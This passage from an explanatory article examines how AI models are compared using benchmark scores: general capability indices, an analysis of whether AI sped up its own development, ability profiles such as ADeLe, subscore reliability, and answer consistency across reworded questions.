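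The difference matters to a company with an unusual task. In the deep world, a high general score would be a good reason to expect success on the task, but in the contingent world it would be a good reason only if developers had trained their models on something similar. Burnham suggests testing which explanation is right with a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not seen in training. Results that followed general capability would support the deep explanation. But outsiders do not know what developers included in the training data, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which makes the well-known ones a biased sample.

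### Putting people on the same scale

The limits of a single score are clearer when the comparison includes people. Most people score almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and barely above chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The logistic equation cannot reproduce this pattern because a higher capability always produces a higher predicted score, so whoever is ahead on one benchmark has to be ahead on all of them.

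In 2026 a group of researchers outside Epoch AI therefore extended the index to four scales and added nine levels of human skill, from the average person to committees of experts. They named the scales after the benchmarks that define them most clearly:

| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
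| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science questions and hard mathematics | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | Long practical tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering tests | Reading and common sense | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the newest models |

The science tests reward broad recall, so the result for science does not mean that models are better scientists than people. On one chemistry test, experts with doctorates in the field answer only 43% of the questions correctly.

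The four-scale version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. That comparison included the human results, so it does not show how much four scales would help someone choosing between AI models. The four scales also required extra assumptions, because only 6% of the possible results existed and, without them, different runs produced different sets of scales. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new release usually improves on the one before it. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. One benefit of a single score is that it is easier to estimate from sparse data.

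### Models from the same period

The median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks includes many easy comparisons. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. METR's results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and any sensible test would rank those two in the same order. Buyers rarely choose between models released years apart, but Epoch AI does not give separate figures for models released at about the same time.

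It is possible to estimate how far the correlation would fall. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at r only because both depend on general capability. In a narrower group, where the spread of capability is a fraction u of what it was, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru² / (1 − r + ru²)

The 17 well-known models for which Ho and colleagues list capabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.37 units. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another. If capabilities are spread evenly within each band, the formula gives:

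| Models compared | Width of the band | Expected correlation between two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All models | | 0.73 |
| Models within one year's progress | 0.55 units | 0.33 |
| The top ten | 0.2 units | 0.06 |

These figures are rough, because the 0.73 comes from a different set of models than the 17 and because benchmarks in the same category probably have more in common than general capability. But the formula shows that benchmark scores can share a strong general factor across several years of models and still be almost uncorrelated among the current leaders. BMI's correlation with body fat weakens in the same way within the overweight range.

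The earlier Open LLM Leaderboard example also supports this, because its positive correlation turned negative among models of similar size. It is only indirect evidence about models from one period, since those models were alike in size rather than release date.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model, making it easier to see when two models are too close to tell apart. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, notes that this allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

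In October, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 one point above GPT-6 Astra. The two organizations rank different models higher, and neither lead is large enough to show which model is better. A buyer would learn more from the separate test results.

For buyers who care about one field, Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. A model gets a score in a field only if it has results between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks, because results closer to 0% or 100% provide little information about capability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may have a low general score even if it is very good in its own field.

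### Measuring whether progress is speeding up

A general score is better suited to questions about progress over several years. Over that long a period, individual benchmarks are too easy or too hard most of the time, and models differ enough for the general factor to dominate. Anthropic used the index for this purpose in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks.

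Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up its own development. If models were doing much of the research, each new model might arrive sooner or improve by more than past trends suggest. The company set its threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. It built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

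Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines, one before a chosen model and one after it. Dividing the second slope by the first shows how much progress sped up. The company did this three times, breaking the line at a different model each time:

| Model at which the line breaks | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
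|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three ratios show faster progress, but the largest is the least reliable. It comes from breaking the line at Opus 4.6, which leaves only two models in the second part, so the slope there depends heavily on Mythos Preview's score. That score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score.

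The method can also find an acceleration where there is none. Ho and colleagues tested their version on simulated data in which progress was steady apart from random noise. It reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. When progress did double in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Anthropic's procedure is not identical, so its error rate may differ.

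Anthropic did look further, and concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. Staff who had worked on the main advances said in interviews that AI had not helped significantly. Early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions proved exaggerated. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because testing ideas also takes computing power. Anthropic also noted that the slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it cannot show how much the model would speed up developing its successors.

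The interviews are the most direct evidence here, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic considers the details of the research sensitive. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Results for later models are mixed. *Over eight months of progress in two*, which discusses the Mythos Preview results, reports Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 points above the earlier trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. At the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 less than one. But Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model at the time, so its score is weak evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving. In September, Mythos 5.1 was in line with the trend since Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

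A rise in general capability cannot show whether a particular danger has increased. Anthropic based its decision to limit access to Mythos Preview on separate tests of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, not on the general score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* investigated the same ability by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index.

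### A scale without a natural unit

Comparing slopes requires the scale to rank models correctly and each point on it to represent the same amount of improvement. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, for example, is the same increase as a rise from 20 to 30. Epoch AI makes a similar claim for its index, saying that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

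Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI capability has no such unit. The distances on Epoch AI's scale come from the logistic curve that its researchers assumed. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an improvement from 88% to 95% on this curve is about one unit of capability, the same as an improvement from 27% to 50%. With a straight line instead, the first improvement would be less than a third as large as the second.

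Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve, so we cannot tell from the data which is right. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem in practice, because most reasonable curves would produce similar charts.

Changes in the benchmarks are a greater concern. Designers create new benchmarks because the best models have mastered the old ones, and they choose tasks that separate the latest models. If the newer tests are more sensitive to the skills that developers are currently improving, steady progress can look like acceleration. The equation can correct for this only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

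Lewis applies this argument to 2024, when the public data seem to show progress speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Later that year, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But researchers also released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times those of earlier benchmarks. The faster progress may therefore come partly from testing models more on what they had just become good at.

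METR's time horizons also seem to show an acceleration in 2024, which looks like independent support. Lewis replies that METR's test combines short, simple tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, so both measures could have the same flaw. He accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive. Ho and colleagues found that the average pace stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year when they removed benchmarks at random, but this check would not reveal a bias that grows over time.

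Stretching or squeezing parts of the scale affects the order of the models much less than the distances between them. Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview scored higher than its earlier models would still hold, but the ratios from 1.86 to 4.28 would change because they compare gains at the top of the scale with gains lower down. If a point represented less improvement at the top than lower down, some or all of the apparent acceleration would disappear, and if it represented more, the true acceleration would be larger than the ratios suggest.

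## Ability profiles: whether separate scores predict more

A doctor who wants to know how much fat and lean tissue a patient with a BMI of 25 has can order a DXA scan. The AI counterpart would be separate ability scores for each model, such as one for logical reasoning and one for knowledge of medicine. Producing such a profile takes more work than averaging test results, so it is only worth producing if it predicts something that the average doesn't.

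The most developed attempt is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). ADeLe places questions and models on the same scales, so people can compare what a task requires with what a model can do.

### How ADeLe works

The researchers first wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of broad fields such as the natural sciences, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions at every level. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, and a question with four options is rated 75%.

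In a well-known psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

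Next, the researchers run a model on the questions and calculate its success rate at each level of a scale. For level 3 in natural sciences, for example, they use only questions that demand no more than level 3 on any other scale, so that other difficulties don't explain most of the failures. They then fit an S-shaped curve to these rates and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences.

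Unlike an average, this figure doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the science questions correctly. If the researchers repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times each, Llama's average would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the figure also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

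The last step is to predict whether a model will succeed at a task. In a simple example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because it has to meet every demand and its second ability is too low. Its strength in the third can't make up for that.

For their main results, however, the researchers used a more flexible method. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to estimate the model's chance of success on a question from the question's 19 ratings. The predictions therefore use the question's ratings and the model's past results, but not the model's 18 ability scores.

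### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. They compared the ratings with two methods that predict success from a question's wording. One converts the words into numbers, known as embeddings, and the other retrains a small Llama model. The figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

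| Questions to predict | 19 ratings | Word embeddings | Retrained Llama | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 | 0.5 |

The ratings have the largest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where users most need predictions. The probabilities predicted from the ratings were off by about 4 percentage points on average on these benchmarks, compared with 12 for the retrained Llama model.

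The total score does much worse in the last column, but the comparison is unfair. A model's average accuracy gives the same prediction for every question, so it can't score above 0.5 at telling the questions apart. A fairer baseline would combine one overall ability for the model with one difficulty rating for each question.

Zhou and colleagues accept that average accuracy is somewhat useful for choosing between systems, which is what most buyers want to do. Their results show that the ratings help predict which questions a particular model will get wrong. Such predictions would help a company that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The results are much weaker evidence that a profile would help a company choose one model for everything.

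Nor does good prediction require anything like 18 abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the version of the study that appeared in *Nature*, repeated the test with fewer ratings:

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 11 broad groups | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most informative | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
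| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

On unfamiliar benchmarks, six ratings do almost as well as all 19. More than half of the improvement over guessing comes from the three ratings in the bottom row, which don't describe abilities. The researchers still advise against dropping the other ratings, because the most informative ones differ between model families.

They also tried predicting success directly from the ability profile, with a formula that compares each ability with the matching demand and averages the results. The area was 0.741 with an arithmetic mean, 0.738 with a geometric mean, and 0.757, the best result, with a mean between the two. The profile alone therefore predicts success, but less well than the random forest did on familiar tasks.

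The predictions were worse for the models that most resemble today's. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the area was 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons step by step. One cause is a shortage of hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the set correctly. GPT-4o also rated the questions, which may have made its failures easier to predict, although Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as predictable (0.818). The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models have appeared since they released the first version in March 2025, and are asking other researchers to help build new versions.

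### Ten domains and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different profile. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides those abilities into ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test results rise and fall together.

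Each domain is worth up to 10 percentage points, and the researchers add the ten scores to get one percentage. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories.

The total is a compensatory score, so a model that could not store any new memories could still reach 90%. If that model worked as an office assistant, it would have to relearn its employer's preferences every morning. Knowing what a model can do therefore requires the ten separate scores, and the percentage adds only a rough idea of how far the model is from the human standard.

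The ADeLe Team object that a profile like this can't predict well because it doesn't put tasks and models on common scales. That is plausible, since you can't tell from a score of 7 out of 10 for reasoning which reasoning problems a model will fail. But they are promoting a rival method, and they don't directly test the two against each other.

### How different models with similar totals are

In ADeLe's results, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step answered 69.8% of the questions correctly, nearly the same as Llama 3.1 405B's 68.3%. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improves logic and arithmetic. Llama is about 29 times as large but did not have that training, so the two models probably have opposite strengths, like the two men with a BMI of 25.

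*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) measures how common such differences are. The researchers built BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, sorted by subject, skill and other features. They ran 15 downloadable models on 32,954 of the English questions and selected the pairs whose overall accuracy differed by no more than five points. For each pair, they averaged the size of the gap across all categories, regardless of which model was ahead in each.

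| | Median pair | Most different pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap by subject | 4.70 points | 8.46 points |
| Average gap by skill | 5.02 points | 7.86 points |

The median gap in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, so the totals don't show most of the difference. Whether 8.46 points is large depends on the consequences of errors. If one model answers 80% of a subject's questions correctly and another answers 71.5%, the second makes about 40% more errors, which matters to whoever has to fix them. For the median pair, the same calculation gives about 24% more errors.

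These differences are still moderate, and 8.46 is the most extreme case. In the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, two models one point apart had hallucination rates of 11% and 50%. A single score is better at summarising accuracy across subjects, because models that are more accurate in science are usually more accurate in art as well. In BenchHub, only 29.5% of all model pairs changed order between science and the art and sports category.

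The effect on the choice of model was also small in the two examples the researchers described in full. For a legal chatbot, they replaced a general set of questions with one on legal reasoning, and the top two models swapped places. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two stayed the same and only the lower ranks changed. A buyer with a shortlist of two or three would have considered the winner either way. None of the 15 models was a leading commercial one, so the gaps among leading commercial models could be larger or smaller.

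### The cost of splitting a score

Dividing a test into categories leaves fewer questions in each, which makes luck more important. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 points. If the test is split into ten categories of 100 questions, the standard error in each category is 4 points. For the gap between two models in one category, it is about 5.7 points, assuming their errors are independent, so a gap of 8 points could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error for each model to 1.3 points in every category would take 10,000 questions in total.

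Checking many categories also makes false alarms more likely, as with the 18 criteria for clinical obesity. If two models are equally good at everything and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, a buyer who checks ten categories has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference.

BenchHub is large enough to avoid most of this problem. It has about 5,500 questions for each of six broad subjects, which gives a standard error of about half a point. If it were divided into its 64 narrower subjects, each would have about 500 questions and a standard error of 1.8 points. Parts of ADeLe have fewer questions, and Zhou and colleagues urge caution about its scale for understanding other minds because it has only about 300.

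Differences between testers add to the error. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results. When several organizations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. A buyer who assembles a profile from different companies' announcements may be comparing testing methods as much as models.

In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a way to decide when a subscore, the score on one part of an exam, is worth reporting. The subscore has to predict the candidate's true subscore, meaning the score they would get on that part with unlimited questions, better than the total score does. A subscore can fail this test when all the parts measure nearly the same thing, because the total comes from more questions and so has less random error.

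Suppose a group of models takes a test of 1,000 questions in ten equal subjects. Their true scores in each subject average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the random error is 4 points. The share of the variation in subject scores that reflects real differences is then 5² / (5² + 4²), or 0.61. How well the total does depends on how closely the subjects go together:

| Correlation between true subject scores | Variation in a true subject score that the total predicts | Variation that the subject score predicts |
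|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a model's total score predicts its chemistry ability better than its chemistry score does. At 0.3, the chemistry score is much better. Subject scores also improve with more questions. With 1,000 in each subject, the subject score predicts 94% of the variation and is better even at a correlation of 0.9, where the total predicts 90%.

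Haberman's criterion can therefore give different answers for the same benchmark, depending on which models are compared. Scores in different subjects are probably much less correlated among the strongest models of one period than among models from several years, which favours subscores. But the true differences between the strongest models are also smaller, so measuring those differences takes more questions. A buyer can use both kinds of score, and the best estimate usually combines them by moving a surprising result on 100 questions part of the way towards the value predicted from the total.

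### Tests that share a label

Subscores are also only as good as the labels on the tests. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, checked what ten popular benchmarks draw on by damaging models and seeing which scores fell. They had an OpenAI model write 2,000 questions for each of ten abilities. For each ability, they found the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that mattered most for answering its questions, and set about 1% of the weights in certain layers to zero. They then ran the damaged model on the benchmarks and calculated

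impact = (original accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 17.9% of the questions in Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions without answer options. After the researchers zeroed the weights for recalling details from a passage, it correctly answered 12.0%. Guessing would score zero, so the impact is the 5.9-point drop divided by 17.9, or 0.33.

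Natural Questions Open and CommonsenseQA both count as tests of knowledge, but they drew on different abilities. CommonsenseQA depended most on inductive reasoning (working out a rule from examples). The abilities that mattered most for Natural Questions Open included long-term knowledge and reasoning about time and space. The models' scores also point in opposite directions:

| | CommonsenseQA | Natural Questions Open |
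|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.7% | 4.7% |

In a profile with a single score for "knowledge", either Qwen or Llama would rank first, depending on which test the designer picked. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction.

Other researchers have found similar mismatches by reading the questions. The ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks set out to measure with the abilities their questions require, and in nine cases found no overlap. Their standard is strict, since they count a benchmark as measuring an ability only if its questions cover a range of difficulty. In BenchHub, 65.1% of the English questions fell outside the subjects their benchmarks are supposed to cover.

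### Whether the abilities are real parts of a model

A DXA scan estimates physical quantities, such as body fat, that exist whether or not anyone measures them. "Logical reasoning" can't be physically isolated from a model and measured, so a critic can object that ability profiles only sort questions into categories that people find natural.

Of the studies here, Kim and colleagues' comes closest to a physical test because it damages the models, and its results give the objection some support. Zeroing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04. The same damage had an impact of 0.24 on Natural Questions Open. If those weights were mainly for arithmetic, the damage should have affected the mathematics test more. Perhaps damage almost anywhere in a model disrupts its recall of obscure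 facts. Results for the three models in the study, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, also matched only moderately on which abilities each benchmark uses.

Another approach is to estimate the number of abilities from the test results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, compared formal models of capability on 19 tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tests share and partly followed language model size. Kearns's own model treats size as a cause of ability and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. It produced two large factors (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%).

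But the S-shaped curve produced almost the same division (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns left size out. So the curve a researcher assumes partly determines whether AI models seem to have one main ability or several.

Kearns also tested his model's predictions. For each of the 19 tests, he estimated abilities from the other 18, used the weaker 80% of results to learn how those abilities relate to the test, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for a rival that used principal components and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. His model beat the rival on 12 tests, but chance could easily have produced the difference between the two models (p = 0.64), and a single test accounts for about 70% of the average improvement. Both models used five abilities, so comparing them doesn't test whether several abilities predict better than one.

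The ADeLe Team reject factor analysis as a way of finding abilities. It misses any ability that all the models in a group have, or that none of them has, because such an ability can't explain the differences between them. They note that studies of language models have found one, two and three factors, depending on the models and tests. They prefer to define the abilities in advance and judge them by how well they predict. They say the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers then check which scales are useful.

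ADeLe's own results suggest that the choice of scales matters somewhat. With the same formula, ADeLe's scales reached 0.757, Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use, reached 0.700, and a list of common uses of AI reached 0.671. ADeLe's scales are therefore more useful than these two alternatives. They can be more useful without matching separate parts of a model, just as waist measurements are useful even though a tape measure can't separate fat from muscle.

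## Average accuracy and consistency: two models with the same score

An ability profile can show that one model is better at law and another at chemistry, but not whether a model that solves a task once will solve it again. Suppose two models attempt the same ten tasks many times. Model A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Model B solves each task 80% of the time. Both have an average accuracy of 80%.

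Now pick one of the ten tasks at random and give it to each model five times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of succeeding all five times | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of succeeding at least once | 80% | Over 99.9% |

Model A's figures are all the same because they depend only on whether the task is one of the eight it can solve. Model B's chance of succeeding on all five attempts is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.

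Model A is better for repetitive, unsupervised work, such as processing the same few kinds of invoice every night. A company can find out which two tasks the model always fails and give them to a person. Model B is better when someone can easily recognize a good answer. For example, a programmer with automatic tests can keep asking until the code passes.

The difference disappears if no task comes up twice. If a job consists of five different tasks drawn at random from a long list, and Model A always solves the same 80% of that list, both models complete the job 33% of the time. For work like that, average accuracy is enough to choose between them.

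### The same question in different words

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured where they fall by rewording benchmark questions. One user might ask "What is the capital of France?" and another "Which city is France's capital?", and a model may answer only one of them correctly.

The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each question, varying the sentence structure or the tone. They discarded rewrites that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. They then removed any that changed the meaning, using two other OpenAI models and a program that checks whether two sentences imply each other. People who reviewed 1,072 pairs agreed with these decisions about 97% to 98% of the time. Between 18 and 21 models answered every version of the questions from six benchmarks, usually seven to ten wordings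 per question.

A question's accessibility is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. If each attempt in the example used a new wording, Model A would have an accessibility of 1 on eight questions and 0 on two, and Model B would have 0.8 on all ten. A model's accessibility profile is the set of these values across a whole benchmark.

If a question has accessibility a, the chance of getting k random wordings all right is aᵏ, and the chance of getting at least one right is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. Averaging each over all questions gives two scores, called Reliable@5 and Access@5 when k = 5. With two wordings, the scores always add up to twice the average accessibility, because a² + 1 − (1 − a)² = 2a. So if two models have the same average accessibility and one scores higher on getting both wordings right, it scores lower by the same amount on getting at least one right.

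Whether a model answered correctly often depended on how the question was worded. For 37% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the typical model was right with some wordings and wrong with others. The figure was 55% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 20% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

Some of this could be ordinary randomness, since a model can also give different answers to the same wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates the two effects as psychologists do, by distinguishing between repeating a test and giving an equivalent version of it. When Faghih and colleagues compared the two effects directly on TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, while answers to different wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Rewording had the larger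 effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark they tried.

In 53% of the 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by no more than two points, the model with the higher Reliable@5 had the lower Access@5. When averages are this close, many reversals follow from the arithmetic and are too small to matter. The gaps in Reliable@5 and Access@5 both exceeded two points in only 11 pairs, and in eight of those chance could not easily explain either gap. The largest reversal was between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead at getting all five wordings right and 9.3 points behind at getting at least one right.

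Across the full range of models, ordinary accuracy is a good guide to consistency, meaning the share of questions a model gets right in every wording. On each benchmark, the two measures put roughly 90% or more of model pairs in the same order. But among 164 pairs with accuracies within three points of each other, the more accurate model was less consistent in 40 cases, 16 of them statistically clear. A buyer choosing between models with close scores therefore needs to test consistency separately.

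### How changes to a model affect breadth and repeatability

Faghih and colleagues also split average accessibility into two factors. Repeatability is the chance that a model will get one wording of a question right if it got another wording right. Effective breadth is average accessibility divided by repeatability, and it is high when successes are spread over many questions. Model A has a breadth of 0.8 and a repeatability of 1, while Model B has a breadth of 1 and a repeatability of 0.8, so both have an average accessibility of 0.8.

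The researchers then examined 119 changes to models. Some replaced a model with a larger one from the same family, some switched on step-by-step reasoning, and others used prompt optimization, in which software searches for better instructions. Here are some of the average results, in percent. BFCL tests whether a model uses software tools correctly.

| Change | Benchmark | Accuracy | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
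|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | GSM8K | 88.0 → 94.6 | 67.7 → 81.0 | 95.7 → 97.8 |
| Reasoning | GSM8K | 89.6 → 92.9 | 70.5 → 78.3 | 96.4 → 97.4 |
| Reasoning | BFCL | 70.6 → 74.9 | 51.4 → 55.2 | 80.9 → 87.5 |
| Reasoning | MMLU | 70.1 → 67.1 | 51.6 → 40.6 | 86.3 → 89.5 |
| Prompt optimization | TruthfulQA | 49.0 → 56.7 | 19.2 → 28.3 | 74.7 → 79.2 |
| Prompt optimization | GSM8K | 92.2 → 89.6 | 60.0 → 57.0 | 97.2 → 97.0 |

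Both factors improved in 36 of 46 steps up in model size. On GSM8K, most of the improvement was in consistency, because the smaller models could already solve nearly every problem in at least one wording.

Turning on reasoning had mixed effects. It raised both breadth and repeatability in all 18 comparisons on TruthfulQA and two mathematics benchmarks. On MMLU it lowered repeatability for all six sizes of Qwen3, while breadth rose for three of them. Qwen3 8B gained 6.2 points of accuracy on MMLU, but the share of questions it got right in every wording fell by 4.4 points, which a company looking only at accuracy would miss.

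Prompt optimization raised both factors in eight of ten cases on TruthfulQA but lowered both in six of ten cases on GSM8K, so a company that has tuned its prompts on one kind of task should test them again on another.

Most of the models in this study are small, and none is among today's leading models. The rewordings were also machine-generated and may not resemble what real users type. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability should always be assessed for specified users and conditions of use. A company could follow that advice by collecting the ways its staff phrase a request. Asking half of the questions in two wordings each takes the same number of answers as an ordinary test, and on the four larger benchmarks Faghih and colleagues found that this was enough to estimate both consistency and the chance of at least one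 success.

### Easy questions that models should always get right

Leading models do much better on simple questions, but they still fail some that most people would find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and a model passes a group only if it answers all four correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

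The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter rule, their scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so each could answer every question correctly but did not do so every time.

An all-or-nothing rule lowers the score of any imperfect model, even one whose errors are random, as it does on GDP.pdf in the Intelligence Index. A model that is right 96% of the time gets all of four independent questions right 85% of the time, and a model that is right 98% of the time does so 92% of the time. The actual results are close to these figures, so the drop is not evidence that the leading models are unusually erratic.

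The gap between the two scores was much larger for weaker models. All 12 models in the researchers' chart scored at least 98.5% when one success in four was enough, but their scores under the stricter rule ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who looked only at the first score would think all 12 were about equally good.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models were more likely to fail than ordinary easy questions. They started each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Those five models were already about a generation old by November, which may be why the newest models did so well.

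Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, so the error rate on those questions was probably at least twice the rate on text-only questions. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. A law firm that works only with text can therefore expect fewer failures than the overall score suggests, while a utility that wants a model to read photographs of gas meters can expect more.

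### Whether agents became more reliable as they became more accurate

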